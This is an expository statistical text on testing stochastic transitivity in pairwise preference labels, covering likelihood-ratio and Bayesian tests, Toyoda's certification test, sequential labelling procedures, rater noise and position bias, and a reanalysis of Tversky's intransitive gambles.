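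An analyst who doesn't know the true probabilities has to use the largest critical value, 2.71, to keep the false rejection rate at 5 per cent in every case. The statistic in the example is 1.44, which is below 2.71. The p-value, which is the chance of a statistic at least this large when an ordering exists, is then about 0.11, so the majority loop is compatible with an ordering. The statistic is well above 0.30, the critical value when all three pairs are tied, but an analyst who knew about the ties would already know that an ordering exists, with all three utilities equal.

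The critical value rises with the number of items. Suppose five items have a true order in which each clearly beats the next, and the other six pairs are almost tied. On average, three of those six shares will fall on the wrong side of 1/2. If k of them do, the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom, and k is distributed like the number of heads in six fair coin flips. The 5 per cent critical value of this mixture is about 8.4.

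*Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* credits Iverson and Falmagne with deriving the most conservative mixture for WST. Its own analysis uses a later method by Davis-Stober, which calculates the weights from the position of the restricted fit. It also shows why counting majority loops is a poor substitute for the test. Two data sets with two three-item loops each violated WST significantly, while three others with four loops each fitted well. Several loops with shares near 1/2 are weaker evidence against WST than one loop in which every majority is large.

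The test assumes that labels are independent, that each pair's probability stays the same, and that there are enough labels for the large-sample distribution to be accurate. It has little power against a loop with small margins because it requires a convincing majority for every pair in the loop. With three items and 100 labels per pair, the share of labels that agree with the loop must be at least 0.59 for every pair. If all three true probabilities are 0.60, this happens in only about 24 per cent of experiments. Raising the power to 80 per cent would take about 240 labels per pair.

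### Separate tests for each pair

A simpler approach is to test each pair separately with a binomial test, which gives the probability that a fair coin would produce a majority at least as large as the one observed. If the majorities for three pairs are significant and form a loop, the analyst rejects WST. Biologists have used such tests on the choices of honey bees and gray jays.

If the analyst names one loop in advance, requiring every pair in it to pass a one-sided 5 per cent test is valid without correction. As with loops predicted from single labels, if an ordering holds, at least one pair has a probability of 1/2 or less in the loop's direction, so the chance that every pair passes is at most 5 per cent. With three items, the likelihood-ratio test is nearly equivalent because its statistic depends on the weakest majority in the loop.

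Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, point out that five items have 20 possible loops of three, and that several studies examined only one of them. Failing to find one particular loop does not show that WST holds, because WST rules out all of them. Testing every pair separately increases the chance of a false rejection.

For example, take the five items whose neighbours are clearly ordered and whose other six pairs are almost tied. With 20 labels per pair, an ordinary two-sided 5 per cent test requires at least 15 labels to favour the same item. Each near-tie has about a 2 per cent chance of reaching that number in the wrong direction, and one such error is enough to complete a loop with the neighbouring pairs. The chance of a false rejection is therefore about 12 per cent.

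The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With ten pairs, each test uses a 0.5 per cent level, so a majority needs at least 17 of 20 labels to be significant. This lowers the chance of a false rejection to below 1 per cent in this example, but it also reduces power. If a real loop of three has probabilities of 0.7, all three majorities reach the uncorrected threshold of 15 labels in about 7 per cent of experiments, and reach 17 in about 0.1 per cent. The likelihood-ratio test doesn't require each majority to be significant separately, so it can combine moderate conflicts spread over several pairs.

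Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2021), in *On testing transitivity in online preference learning*, use binomial tests on labels that arrive one at a time. Their procedure stops when it has enough evidence to decide whether WST holds, and it limits the chance of wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting WST. This guarantee holds only if every comparison probability is more than a chosen distance h from 1/2. The number of labels needed grows roughly with the square of the number of items and with 1/h², so halving h from 0.10 to 0.05 requires about four times as many labels.

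They also prove that, even with such an assumption about margins, testing moderate or strong stochastic transitivity takes an infinite expected number of labels in the worst case. WST depends only on which side of 1/2 each probability falls, and a minimum margin makes that possible to determine. The stronger conditions also depend on how the probabilities compare with one another, and two probabilities can be arbitrarily close even if both are far from 1/2.

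### Bayes factors

A Bayesian analyst instead compares the probabilities of the observed labels under two hypotheses. The ratio of these probabilities is the Bayes factor. Each hypothesis needs a prior distribution, which describes how plausible the possible comparison probabilities are before any labels are observed. The posterior distribution is the prior updated by the labels.

Klugkist, Kato and Hoijtink (2005), in *Bayesian model selection using encompassing priors*, give a convenient method for testing hypotheses made of inequalities, such as WST. The analyst sets a prior that doesn't impose the inequalities, then finds the proportion of the prior and the proportion of the posterior that satisfy them. The posterior proportion divided by the prior proportion is the Bayes factor for the restricted model against the unrestricted one.

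If every combination of probabilities for three items is equally plausible, the prior probability of WST is 3/4. After the 300 labels in the example, its posterior probability is about 16 per cent. The Bayes factor for WST against the unrestricted model is 0.16/0.75, or about 0.21. When WST is compared with the hypothesis that it is false, the Bayes factor is about 16 to 1 against an ordering. The likelihood-ratio test could not reject an ordering on the same labels.

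The two methods disagree because they treat near-ties differently. The likelihood-ratio test must limit false rejections even when C's probability of beating A is just below 1/2, however implausible that value is. The Bayesian calculation averages over all values the prior allows, and most of those that fit the labels well are above 1/2. This makes it better at detecting small loops, but it doesn't limit the false rejection rate in the worst case. If A clearly beats B, B clearly beats C, and A and C are almost tied, the Bayes factor exceeds 10 to 1 against an ordering in about 23 per cent of experiments. Collecting more labels does not reduce that figure as long as A and C remain almost tied.

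A Bayes factor can also favour an ordering, which a non-significant test cannot do. When WST is compared with the unrestricted model, the strength of that support is limited. The posterior proportion satisfying WST cannot exceed 1, so the factor cannot exceed the reciprocal of the prior proportion. This limit is 4/3 with three items. With five items, the proportion under the same kind of prior is 120/1,024, and the limit is about 8.5. Comparing WST with its violation removes the limit.

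The prior also matters, because giving every combination of probabilities equal weight makes an analyst with five items 88 per cent sure, before seeing any data, that no ordering exists. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, instead use a prior that shrinks unexplained cycles towards zero unless the data support them. They report posterior probabilities for weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity, which they propose as a replacement for separate hypothesis tests. With either kind of prior, an analyst should check whether a reasonable change to the prior alters the conclusion.

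Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014), in *Transitive in our preferences, but transitive in different ways*, used Bayesian model selection to compare the main probabilistic models of transitive and intransitive choice. They reanalysed seven earlier experiments and ran a new one under time pressure. Most individuals satisfied transitivity, but different models fitted different people, and the type of model that fitted each person largely stayed the same across conditions. This method ranks only the models that the analyst includes, so the best of them may still fit badly.

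### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence against WST comes from Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Tversky designed five gambles, a to e, to produce a loop in preferences. Gamble a paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the probability of winning by 1/24, so gamble e paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Expected value rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black sector of a disc, so small differences in probability were easy to overlook.

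Tversky predicted that some people would ignore the small differences in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the one with the larger prize. Between a and e, they would notice the difference and choose e. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

He invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern. In each of five weekly sessions, they chose four times between the gambles in each of the ten pairs, which gave 20 choices per pair. Choices between other gambles separated the repetitions, to make it harder for students to remember earlier answers. The first student chose a over b 75 per cent of the time, b over c 85 per cent, c over d 80 per cent and d over e 85 per cent, but chose e over a 85 per cent of the time.

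Six of the eight students had majority preferences that violated WST, and Tversky's likelihood-ratio test rejected WST at the 5 per cent level for five of them. He calculated the statistic by moving the violating shares to 1/2, and compared it with an ordinary chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each share he had moved. Two of the five rejections were narrow, with statistics of 7.84 against a critical value of 7.81 and 6.02 against 5.99.

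Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with a distribution that accounts for the boundary. Regenwetter and colleagues report that only one student's violation remained significant. The correction had little effect on the experiment's reputation. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky in the preceding 20 years and fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne.

Tversky's published shares show that part of the problem was the statistic. He moved three of the fourth student's shares, which gave a statistic of 15.94, the largest in the experiment. But the order c, d, e, b, a conflicts with only two of that student's majorities, 60 per cent for e over c and 65 per cent for b over c, and moving those two shares gives a statistic of just 2.6. For the first student, the closest ordering gives 9.3 instead of Tversky's 11.82. The other students' statistics were all below 8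 even by his method. With the critical value of 8.4 for five items, only the first student's violation is significant, which matches Iverson and Falmagne's count.

The other loops should not be attributed to chance. Tversky noted that his test ignored the predicted location and direction of the violations. Because he predicted the loop from a to e and back to a, we can test it directly with binomial tests on its five pairs. The first, third and sixth students each chose in the predicted direction at least 15 times out of 20 on all five pairs. If a student's choices follow an ordering, the chance of this result is at most 2.1 per cent, the chance of 15 or more heads in 20 coin flips. If all eight students had orderings, three or more of them would show this result in fewer than one in 2,000 experiments.

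The selection of the eight students does not explain this, since it used data from a separate session. But because they were selected, three out of eight is not an estimate of how common such loops are among students in general. The calculation also assumes that the repeated choices were independent, which the intervening gambles made more plausible but could not guarantee. If they were independent, the experiment provides good evidence that some students' choice probabilities fit no utility ordering. The general test missed most of this evidence because it had to allow for every possible ordering and did not take successful predictions into account.

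A Bayesian reanalysis by Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson in 2005 also supported Tversky's conclusion. Regenwetter and colleagues object that its candidate models did not include mixtures of orderings. That objection affects whether any student held an intransitive preference at a given moment, but not whether a utility ordering fits the student's choice probabilities.

### When the test does not reject

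A non-significant result from any of these tests is not evidence for an ordering, even in a reasonably large experiment. Suppose the true probabilities of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A are each 0.55, so no ordering exists. With 100 labels per pair, the likelihood-ratio test rejects an ordering in only about 1.4 per cent of experiments. This is lower than its rejection rate in the near-tie case, where an ordering does exist.

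Treating non-rejection as evidence of an ordering also favors analysts with poor data, because those who collect fewer labels are more likely to find no significant violation. A fitted ranking is not evidence of an ordering either, because many procedures return one whatever the preferences are. Haddenhorst and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which produce a complete ranking even from cyclic preferences. The result then depends largely on the order in which the algorithm compared the items. Certifying an ordering requires a test with the hypotheses reversed, such as Toyoda's.

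## Tests that can certify an ordering, and their limits

Toyoda's test for certifying an ordering is a likelihood-ratio test whose null hypothesis is that weak stochastic transitivity (WST) fails. It measures how far the labels are from the nearest loop, whereas tests that take the ordering as the null hypothesis measure how far the labels are from the nearest ordering.

### The distance to the nearest loop

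Suppose raters have labelled each of three pairs n times, and the majorities put item 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 1 over 3. These majorities fit an ordering, but the true preferences might still form either of two loops. If the true loop is 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, only the majority on items 1 and 3 is wrong. If it is 3 over 2, 2 over 1 and 1 over 3, the majorities on the other two pairs are wrong.

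For each loop, the test moves the shares that conflict with it to 1/2 and adds up the penalties. The penalty for moving a share x is D(x), as in the older likelihood-ratio test. If p12, p23 and p13 now stand for the observed shares, the statistic for these three items is the smaller of D(p13) and D(p12) + D(p23). With more items, the statistic is the smallest of these values across all triples. It is zero if the majorities in any triple already form a loop. At the 5 per cent level, the test certifies an ordering when the statistic exceeds about 4.23.

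Take two data sets with 100 labels per pair. In both, raters prefer item 1 to item 3 in 70 labels.

| | p12 = p23 = 0.62 | p12 = p23 = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the loop 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| Cost of the loop 3 over 2, 2 over 1, 1 over 3 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Statistic | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| p-value | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Result | WST certified | Nothing certified |

The labels in the second data set are compatible with probabilities that fit no ordering, even though they show no loop and all three majorities point the same way as in the first. A share of 0.55 is only one standard error from 1/2, so items 1 and 2 might be tied, and so might items 2 and 3. If both pairs were tied, an ordering would require all three utilities to be equal and raters to be split evenly between items 1 and 3. The share of 0.70 makes an even split very unlikely. If the shares stayed the same, about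 212 labels per pair would be enough to certify an ordering.

The test can certify that an ordering exists even when two items are nearly tied. With shares of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.70, the better-fitting loop has a misfit of 5.8, which is large enough for certification. Items 1 and 2 both clearly beat item 3, so an ordering exists whichever of them is better. The test does not necessarily determine which ordering is correct.

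Three items of equal quality are a harder case. An ordering exists, but the test can hardly ever certify it because tiny changes to the probabilities would create a loop. With many labels per pair, the test certifies the ordering in only about 0.4 per cent of experiments, and collecting more labels doesn't help. Certifying an ordering of many items is therefore likely to be difficult if three of them are about equally good.

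The two likelihood-ratio tests can't contradict each other. The older test can reject an ordering only when the majorities form a loop, and in that case Toyoda's statistic is zero. But both tests can fail to reject on the same data. The earlier example, with majorities of 60, 60 and 56 out of 100 around a loop, neither refutes nor certifies an ordering.

### Why more items need no correction

The critical value comes from the case in which a false certification is most likely. Suppose raters are evenly split between items 1 and 2 and between items 2 and 3, but always prefer 3 to 1, so no ordering fits. The test can wrongly certify an ordering only if the sample shares on the tied pairs by chance make the loop 1 over 2, 2 over 3, 3 over 1 look implausible. In a quarter of experiments, neither the share preferring 1 to 2 nor the share preferring 2 to 3 is below 1/2, and the statistic is zero.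 In half, one share is below 1/2, and the statistic follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. In the remaining quarter, both are below 1/2, and the distribution has two degrees of freedom. This mixture exceeds 2.95 in 10 per cent of experiments, 4.23 in 5 per cent and 7.29 in 1 per cent.

These values apply to any number of items. Fifteen items have 455 triples, but testing them all requires no correction such as Bonferroni's, because every triple must pass. An analyst needs a correction when one false result among many is enough for a false conclusion. If raters have compared all pairs and no ordering exists, at least one triple violates WST, and the test can certify an ordering only if that triple passes. The chance of this is at most 5 per cent, however many other triples there are.

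Toyoda proves that, for any number of labels, the worst-case false certification rate is exactly the same for m items as for three. The 5 per cent figure is a large-sample result, but it holds uniformly, so the same number of labels is enough to bring the rate close to 5 per cent for all comparison probabilities, even those very close to a tie.

Extra items reduce power instead, since each new triple gives the test another chance to fail. The table uses a normal approximation to estimate how many labels per pair the test needs for an 80 per cent chance of certifying a true ordering. It assumes that the better item has the same probability of winning in every pair.

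| Probability that the better item wins | 3 items | 10 items | 15 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 860 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 0.60 | 210 | 510 | 580 |
| 0.65 | 95 | 220 | 250 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Going from ten items to fifteen increases the labels per pair by only about 14 per cent, but the number of pairs rises from 45 to 105. At a probability of 0.60, the total therefore rises from about 23,000 labels to about 61,000.

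Toyoda's condition for high power has the same form. Let Δ be the smallest amount for which changing comparison probabilities by at most Δ each could destroy the ordering. The chance of missing the ordering approaches zero if nΔ²/ln m grows without limit, where n is the number of labels per pair and m is the number of items. Whether a weaker condition would also suffice is an open question.

His simulations used 3, 10 and 15 items with between 100 and 900 labels per pair, and 2,000 data sets for each setting. In the least favourable case, the false certification rate stayed close to 5 per cent throughout. When items 1, 2 and 3 formed a real loop in which each beat the next with probability 0.6, the test never certified an ordering. Its power generally increased with the number of labels and the margin.

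The theory requires the same number of labels on every pair, which is its main practical restriction. Toyoda leaves unequal numbers of labels and missing pairs to future work. Unequal numbers seem easier to handle, since the argument for requiring every triple to pass does not depend on equal numbers. Missing pairs are harder because checking triples is then not enough.

Haddenhorst (2022), in *Testing Coherence and Identifying Winners in Dueling Bandits*, had already studied a likelihood-ratio test that has the same null hypothesis and allows unequal numbers of labels. Its bound on false certifications is looser, and loosens further as items are added. By his formula, the 5 per cent critical value would be about 5.0 for three items and 12.6 for ten. The bound also holds separately for each set of comparison probabilities, so it may need more labels to become accurate when some pairs are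 nearly tied.

Certifying an ordering justifies using methods that require only WST. *Rank Aggregation under Weak Stochastic Transitivity via a Maximum Score Estimator* (Zhang and Chen, 2025) proposes one for combining comparisons into a ranking. Certifying WST doesn't justify fitting a Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model, because both also require strong stochastic transitivity (SST).

### Collecting labels until the answer is clear

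An analyst who can request more labels doesn't have to accept an inconclusive result. For each pair, the sequential procedure of Haddenhorst and colleagues tracks the share of labels favoring one item until that share is far enough from 1/2 to show which item raters prefer, then draws an arrow from the preferred item to the other. The basic version continues until every pair has an arrow. It then returns the conclusion that an ordering exists if the arrows contain no loop, and that none exists if they do.

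The analyst chooses the minimum margin h in advance, and the simplest stopping rule then gives every pair the same number of labels:

labels per pair = ln(m(m − 1)/(2a)) / (2h²), rounded up

Here a is the permitted rate for both kinds of error. The fraction m(m − 1)/2 is the number of pairs, and it enters the formula because one wrong arrow can lead to a wrong conclusion. With ten items and a 5 per cent error rate, the cost depends on h as follows:

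| Minimum margin h | Labels per pair | Total labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 341 | 15,345 |
| 0.05 | 1,361 | 61,245 |
| 0.01 | 34,012 | 1,530,540 |

Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that any procedure with the same guarantees needs, in the worst case, on the order of (m²/h²) ln(1/a) labels in total. Their procedure exceeds this bound by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of m, so its worst-case total cannot be improved much.

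A more efficient rule stops labelling a pair when one item has a large enough lead in wins over the other. The required lead depends on the number of items, the error rate and h, but not on the pair's true margin. In Toyoda's simulations, with h = 0.04 and ten items, one item had to be more than 42 wins ahead. Reaching that lead takes about 430 labels on average if the better item wins with probability 0.55, and about 140 if it wins with probability 0.65.

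With margins of 0.05, the sequential procedure generally had higher power than the likelihood-ratio test. With margins of 0.15, the likelihood-ratio test reached high power with fewer labels, particularly for fifteen items. This is because tripling the margin cuts the number of labels needed to reach a fixed lead to a third, but cuts the number the likelihood-ratio test needs to about a ninth.

The procedure depends heavily on the assumption about margins. If raters are evenly split on a pair, the lead drifts at random until it reaches the threshold, and the procedure draws an arrow in an arbitrary direction. Toyoda ran it on the case with two tied pairs in which raters always prefer item 3 to item 1. The false certification rate rose with the number of labels, to far above 5 per cent. With unlimited labels it would reach 75 per cent, because three of the four possible combinations of arrows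 on the tied pairs do not complete a loop. An analyst usually can't know in advance that no pair is this close, so a certificate from this procedure is only as reliable as the choice of h.

Haddenhorst and colleagues also give a version that doesn't require knowing h. Its threshold grows slowly as labels accumulate, so that it controls both errors as long as no pair is exactly tied. This increases the number of labels needed by only a small factor, of order ln ln(1/h) when the true margins are about h. However, exact ties can keep the procedure running indefinitely. If A beats B and B beats C, but A and C are exactly tied, every procedure of this kind needs an infinite number of labels on average.

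### Pairs that the analyst can skip

Some pairs need no labels. For example, if item 2 beats both 1 and 3, an ordering exists whichever way raters choose between 1 and 3. Haddenhorst and colleagues use this in an improved version of the test, which stops as soon as the results so far form a loop or no possible results on the remaining pairs could create one.

The saving is small when an ordering exists. Two skipped pairs can never share an item. Suppose the analyst skips the pair 1 and 2 and the pair 2 and 3. Whichever of 1 and 3 is better, raters might prefer the worse one to 2, and 2 to the better one, which would complete a loop. So the analyst can skip at most half as many pairs as there are items, which is five of the 45 pairs for ten items. (Haddenhorst and colleagues give a smaller maximum, (m + 1)/3 rounded down. This seems to be a slip, since with four items the analyst can skip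 both the top two and the bottom two if each of the top two beats each of the bottom two.)

In one experiment, six items had a true ordering in which the better item in any pair won with probability 0.6. The improved version needed 25,639 labels on average, about 1 per cent fewer than the basic version's 25,919. The reduction was much larger when no ordering existed, because one established loop is enough to end the test.

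Without a formula linking the pairs, certifying WST requires labels on almost every pair. If raters have compared only a tenth of the pairs, more labels on those pairs can show whether an ordering fits them, but they can't show that WST holds for the rest.

### Why no procedure can always settle the stronger conditions

Even with a minimum margin h, tests of moderate or strong stochastic transitivity have an infinite expected number of labels in the worst case. Haddenhorst and colleagues proved this for every procedure that always stops and keeps both error rates below chosen levels under 1/2. Their theorem also covers relaxed stochastic transitivity, which requires the margin of p_ik to be at least a fixed fraction ν of the larger of the other two margins. Haddenhorst's thesis adds the condition that ν exceeds 2h. If it doesn't, any probabilities that satisfy WST and the minimum margin also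 satisfy the relaxed condition.

The proof reduces the problem to one about a biased coin. Take p12 = 0.7, p23 = 0.8 and p13 = 0.8. SST holds because p13 equals the larger of the other two probabilities, but it would fail if p13 were lower by any amount r. Only labels on items 1 and 3 can distinguish these cases, so the procedure has to decide whether a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.8 − r.

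For error rates of 5 per cent, a standard bound from information theory gives the minimum expected number of tosses when the true probability is 0.8:

| Alternative probability | Expected tosses, at least |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 103 |
| 0.79 | about 8,700 |
| 0.799 | about 850,000 |

A single test of SST must be able to detect all these alternatives, because the size of a violation isn't known in advance. When p13 is exactly 0.8, the test's expected number of labels must therefore exceed every number that could appear in the right-hand column. Those numbers have no upper limit, so the expectation is infinite. An example with p13 = 0.7 gives the same result for moderate stochastic transitivity (MST).

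WST can be certified if every margin exceeds h, because a probability then can't cross 1/2 without moving by more than 2h, and a limited number of labels can detect a change that large. The same assumption doesn't help with SST, because the threshold for satisfying SST is not 1/2. In the example, the threshold is 0.8 and all three margins are at least 0.2.

The theorem concerns procedures that must give the right answer with high probability, however small the violation. It doesn't rule out detecting violations of a stated size. If the analyst assumes that p13 is either at least 0.8 or at most 0.7, a few hundred labels are enough to solve the coin problem. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) develops the same approach for generalised Thurstone models.

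The theorem also allows tests that are sometimes inconclusive. An analyst could hope to certify SST when p13 is clearly larger than both other probabilities, such as 0.9 instead of 0.8, and accept an inconclusive result when it isn't. Toyoda calls a test that certifies SST an important next step, partly because SST allows more efficient estimates of the comparison probabilities.

### Models that lie entirely on the boundary

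The situation is worse for the Bradley-Terry model. Haddenhorst proves a more general theorem, which applies when one hypothesis contains probabilities arbitrarily close to those of the other, the comparison probabilities are above zero, and the error rates are below about 42 per cent. He uses it on the Plackett-Luce model, in which a rater picks a favourite from a set of items. Each item has a positive weight, and the chance of picking it is its weight divided by the total weight of the set. With sets of two, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

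Under Bradley-Terry, p12 = 0.7 and p23 = 0.8 fix p13 at about 0.903, so any other value, however close, violates the model. Haddenhorst's proof for larger sets works the same way. The probabilities for all sets that contain item 1 determine the weights. The proof keeps these probabilities fixed and very slightly changes those for one other set.

SST has an interior, where small changes to the probabilities don't break it. Bradley-Terry has none, because arbitrarily small changes can make any set of probabilities that fits the model violate it. A test therefore can't certify that Bradley-Terry holds exactly, even if the test is allowed to end without a conclusion. With a fixed number of labels, data that fit the model can be almost impossible to distinguish from data that violate it, so a test that rarely certifies violations must also rarely certify true fits. An analyst can still detect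 departures from the model above a given size, or certify that any departure is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

Haddenhorst extends the result to mixtures of orderings and to the Mallows model, in which each label follows a ranking drawn at random around one central ranking. In both cases, a procedure that must always decide correctly has no finite worst-case expected number of labels, even if every margin exceeds h. The set of mixtures does have an interior, however. With three items and comparison probabilities p12 = 0.7, p23 = 0.8 and p13 = 0.8, for instance, all the triangle inequalities still hold after small changes to any of the probabilities.

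## Rater noise and disagreement between raters

A comparison probability reflects raters' preferences, their mistakes in recording them, and differences between raters. The tests so far use only this combined probability, so noise and disagreement can leave a test's conclusion intact, weaken it or reverse it, depending on how they change the probabilities.

### Labels flipped at a constant rate

Suppose raters press the wrong button with probability e, which is below 1/2 and the same for every pair. Let p_ij be the comparison probability without these slips and p′_ij the probability with them. A label favours i if the rater prefers i and presses correctly, or prefers j and slips, so

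p′_ij = (1 − e)p_ij + e(1 − p_ij)

Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

p′_ij − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(p_ij − 1/2)

If raters slip and record the wrong choice with the same probability e < 1/2 on every pair, this multiplies every margin (the distance of a choice probability from 1/2) by 1 − 2e. No probability crosses 1/2, and the probabilities keep their order of size, so weak, moderate and strong stochastic transitivity (WST, MST and SST) hold with the slips exactly when they hold without them. The random error in an observed share hardly changes while the margin shrinks, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)².

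Bradley-Terry does not generally survive. The table starts from the probabilities 0.7, 0.8 and 0.903, which fit the model exactly.

| Flip rate e | p12 | p23 | p13 | p13 that Bradley-Terry predicts from p12 and p23 | Labels needed, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.903 | 0.903 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.823 | 0.847 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.742 | 0.776 | 2.8 |
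| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.661 | 0.693 | 6.3 |

With a flip rate of 0.1, about 1,000 labels on items 1 and 3 would bring the gap between 0.823 and 0.847 to two standard errors, if the analyst knew the other two probabilities exactly. A rejection of Bradley-Terry may therefore be due only to careless clicking. The flipped probabilities still fit a generalised Thurstone model, with e + (1 − 2e)F in place of F, where e is the flip rate.

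### Noise that varies by pair

If the flip rate differs between pairs but is below 1/2 on all of them, each margin keeps its sign, so the noise doesn't change whether WST holds. It can, however, create violations of MST and SST. If the rate is 0.4 on items 1 and 3 and zero on the other two pairs, p13 falls from 0.903 to 0.581, which violates both conditions. Uneven noise can also hide a violation of either condition by shrinking the margins on the other two pairs, with which p13 is compared.

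An analyst can estimate flip rates by showing the same person the same pair twice. If the person's preference has not changed and each answer is flipped independently with probability e, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so disagreement in 18 per cent of cases implies a flip rate of 10 per cent. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, applied this method to 327 people who had chosen twice between gambles like Tversky's. The estimated rates ranged from 4 to 13 per cent, depending on the pair.

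WST can fail when raters are wrong more often than right, which may happen when a fluent answer contains an error that few people notice. A flip rate of 0.6 on items 1 and 3 would lower p13 to 0.42 and create a loop. Repeating the question would not reveal this, because flip rates of 0.4 and 0.6 produce the same number of disagreements.

### Position bias and dependent labels

Raters may also favour whichever response appears first. Suppose that one time in five a rater picks the first response without reading either. If the software shows the two responses in random order, this has the same effect as a flip rate of 0.1. If the order is fixed for each pair, the bias can produce any of the errors a test is meant to avoid. For example, suppose three responses are equally good, and the software always shows 1 before 2, 2 before 3, and 3 before 1. Each response then beats the next with probability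 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the choice probabilities form a loop even though the responses are tied.

Showing responses in a fixed order can also hide a loop. Suppose unbiased raters would prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, each with probability 0.55, and the software always shows the lower-numbered response first. If the bias towards the first response raises p12 and p23 to 0.64 and p13 from 0.45 to 0.56, the ordering 1, 2, 3 fits. The remedy is to randomise the display order and record it. Rastogi and colleagues allow for a setting in which "i against j" and "j against i" have separate probabilities, as when i and j are football teams and the first plays at home. An analyst can likewise treat the two display orders separately to check whether position matters.

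Dependence between labels changes the tests' error rates but not the choice probabilities. If 100 labels on a pair come from ten raters who each label it ten times and always repeat their first answer, they give only as much information as ten independent labels. In the earlier near-tie, where A clearly beats B, B clearly beats C, and raters are evenly divided between A and C, six of the ten raters preferring C is enough to raise the likelihood-ratio statistic to 4.03, above the critical value of 2.71. The test then falsely rejects an ordering in 38 per cent of experiments instead of 5 per cent. In the least favourable case for certification, Toyoda's test would falsely certify an ordering in about 36 per cent of experiments.

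Other kinds of dependence make loops harder to find. Raters who remember preferring A to B and B to C may choose A over C just to be consistent.

### Consistent raters and circular majorities

Even if no rater makes a mistake, disagreement between raters can produce a cycle in their combined preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, by Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), gives a reward-modelling example of the Condorcet paradox in which three raters privately score three responses.

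| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Response 2 | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Response 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Each rater always prefers the response they score higher, so each has a complete ranking. Raters 1 and 3 prefer response 1 to response 2, raters 2 and 3 prefer response 2 to response 3, and raters 1 and 2 prefer response 3 to response 1. If each label comes from a rater drawn at random, p12, p23 and p31 are all 2/3. These probabilities violate weak stochastic transitivity (WST), but a mixture of the three raters' orderings fits them perfectly.

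With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, a Bradley-Terry fit gives all the responses the same score and predicts an even split on each pair, though two thirds of the raters agree on each one. Munos and colleagues show in a similar example that a slight change in the proportions of three rater types moves the top score from one response to another. A language model trained only to maximise the score would then switch completely to the new top response. They propose training on the preference probabilities directly, which in this example makes the model give each response about a third of the time.

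Regenwetter and colleagues describe how one person can produce the same pattern. In their example, an advisor chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each in 20 meetings out of 30. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest place. A second advisor makes each of the first two choices 90 per cent of the time and chooses the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 per cent of the time. His choices satisfy WST, but no changes of location could explain them.

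### Testing for a mixture of orderings

The second advisor's choice probabilities violate the triangle inequality. Since p31 = 1 − p13, p12 + p23 + p31 cannot exceed 2 under a mixture. The sum is exactly 2 for the three raters and 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1 for the second advisor.

Random flips affect this hypothesis differently from WST. Flipping a label has the same effect as reading it from the reversed ranking, so a mixture with flips is still a mixture. But flips can also turn probabilities that no mixture fits into ones that a mixture does fit. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 0.7, the probabilities sum to 2.1 and no mixture fits. A flip rate of 0.1 lowers each probability to 0.66 and the sum to 1.98, which a mixture can fit. No number of labels would then reveal the violation. WST still fails, since 0.66 is above 1/2.

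Regenwetter and colleagues' test compares the observed shares with all the triangle inequalities at once. If the shares satisfy them, the mixture fits. If they don't, the analyst runs a likelihood-ratio test like the one for WST, with the closest mixture in place of the closest ordering. Five items give 20 triangle inequalities. With six or more items, the triangle inequalities are no longer enough to show that the mixture fits, so the test must include further inequalities.

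The mixture hypothesis is slightly more restrictive than weak stochastic transitivity (WST) in one sense. If all combinations of probabilities for three items are equally likely, two thirds fit a mixture and three quarters satisfy WST.

Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to 107 data sets that pool choices from many people, most of them from published studies of intransitivity. The shares fell outside the mixture model in 12 data sets, and the violation was significant at the 5 per cent level in four. About five significant violations would be unsurprising by chance alone. For the first student in Tversky's experiment, the five shares around the loop add up to 4.10, which exceeds the mixture model's maximum of 4, but the violation was not significant.

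Their own experiment closely followed Tversky's, but with different prizes, ranging from $22.40 to $28.00. Eighteen people made 20 choices between the gambles in each pair from a set of five, with other choices in between. The researchers concluded that the results were compatible with transitive preferences that vary over time.

These results are failures to reject, so they do not prove that the data come from a mixture of transitive preferences. According to Birnbaum, Regenwetter and colleagues say their test has high power against a person who follows a single intransitive pattern, but concede that they had not examined mixtures that include intransitive patterns. Youmbi (2024), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences*, tested the mixture hypothesis on a different kind of data, the spending of British households, and found evidence against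 it.

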